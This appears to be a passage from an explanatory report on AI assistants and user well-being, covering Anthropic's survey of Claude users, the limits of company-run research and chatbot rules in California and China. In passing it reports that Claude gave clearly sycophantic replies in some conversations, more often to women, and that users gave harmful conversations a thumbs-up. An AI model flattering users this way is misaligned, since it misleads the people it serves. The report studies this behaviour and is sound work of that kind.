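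In March, about 70% of participants said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same share as in surveys of the general public. The time they spent on Claude, the number of conversations they had and how long they had been users were almost unrelated to any of the four measures. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* notes that the researchers found no sign of lower well-being even among the heaviest 1% of users, though that group was small.

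How people approached AI was more informative. The researchers measured what they called intentionality, which is whether participants used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, intentionality had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capabilities and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction. The correlations with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened once the researchers adjusted for people who give high ratings to everything.

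The strongest link, between self-knowledge and intentionality, may come partly from how the two were measured. The researchers measured self-knowledge by asking people whether they rely on their own judgment when making decisions, and intentionality by asking whether their use of AI was a considered choice. People who see themselves as deliberate are likely to agree with both.

The near-zero link between time spent and well-being doesn't show that heavy use is harmless. Anthropic points out that averages may hide differences between people. People who feel well may also take on bigger projects and use Claude more, which could mask some harm. The survey compared lighter and heavier Claude users but included no non-users, so it doesn't contradict the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

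Three of the four measures didn't change significantly by September. The average capabilities score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Scores fell most on the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make them feel less capable.

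In the interviews, 25% of the youngest group mentioned a skill that had got worse since they began using AI, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported such a loss didn't rate their capabilities significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as part of their capabilities. If so, a programmer could lose the ability to write code unaided and report no loss, because they now understand the question differently. Repeated surveys at Delft couldn't detect this shift in standards either. Testing people's skills without AI would help, but the researchers didn't do so.

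Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other limits of the survey. Participants were paid volunteers, many of them heavy users and subscribers. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28% completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, so the results may miss some who were unhappy with it. The study supports no conclusion about whether Claude improves or harms people's lives, and Anthropic doesn't claim one.

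### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose the questions in both studies, and a version of Claude rated conversations or interviewed users. Neither study had passed outside peer review when the press reported on it. The work is more credible because Anthropic published unflattering findings, such as users giving harmful conversations a thumbs-up. But it could have withheld those findings without outsiders knowing.

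Companies can study private conversations that outside researchers can't see. Anthropic found that in the spring of 2026, 8% of women's conversations with Claude contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6% of men's. Differences in topic explained much, but not all, of the gap. By September the rates had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men. Outside researchers would have had trouble finding the difference or checking that it had shrunk.

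Anthropic's *enabling independent research* acknowledges that analyses published by AI developers often answer the developers' own questions. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude usage data. It paid for the analyses and reviewed every result before passing it on, partly to protect users' privacy. This improves on studies that a company designs alone, but outsiders still need the company's permission. Zhao and colleagues didn't need a company's permission for their trial, but they couldn't analyse conversations across the whole platform.

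Anthropic is also testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want it to interact with them, and plans to measure whether this makes their use more intentional. If Anthropic assigns the feature at random, the study would provide better evidence of cause and effect than the survey. It would not establish whether more intentional use improves people's lives.

### Minimums set by law

A legal minimum differs from a company's guideline because neither the company nor a satisfied user can waive it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

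If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator has to make clear that they aren't. Operators also need a procedure for keeping their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring people at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators have to report to the state each year on their crisis referrals.

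Lawmakers only have to agree that some outcomes are bad on almost any theory of a good life, and that people deserve to know what they are talking to. They left out more contested matters, such as a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back.

The man who asks for reassurance would gain little from SB 243, because he is an adult, knows he is using software, and isn't suicidal. Even if he were 16, he wouldn't see the reminders. At 20 minutes an evening, he would spend 30 hours with the assistant in three months, but no session would come close to three hours.

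China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would have to show a reminder to anyone who used a service for two hours without a break, and let users leave easily. They could not design services to replace social contact or encourage dependence. They would also have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, and intervene in cases of extreme distress or addiction. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation.

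Under such a duty, a provider might notice the man's ninety evenings, but it would have to monitor how he felt and how much he relied on it, and the authorities might gain access to those records. The draft also required services to respect state limits on political content. In Laukkonen and colleagues' terms, a state can impose goals on users as easily as a company can, and a state is harder to leave.

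Both governments direct these rules mainly at chatbots that act like people. It is less clear how far the rules apply to general-purpose assistants. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) described Claude as not designed for emotional support and connection. Yet of about 639,000 conversations from the spring of 2026 that Anthropic examined, roughly 6% came from people asking what they should do in their personal lives. California's definition depends partly on what a system can do, so an assistant that remembers its users might qualify regardless of what its maker intended.

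Even a broad definition of companionship would leave out most of what people do with AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.
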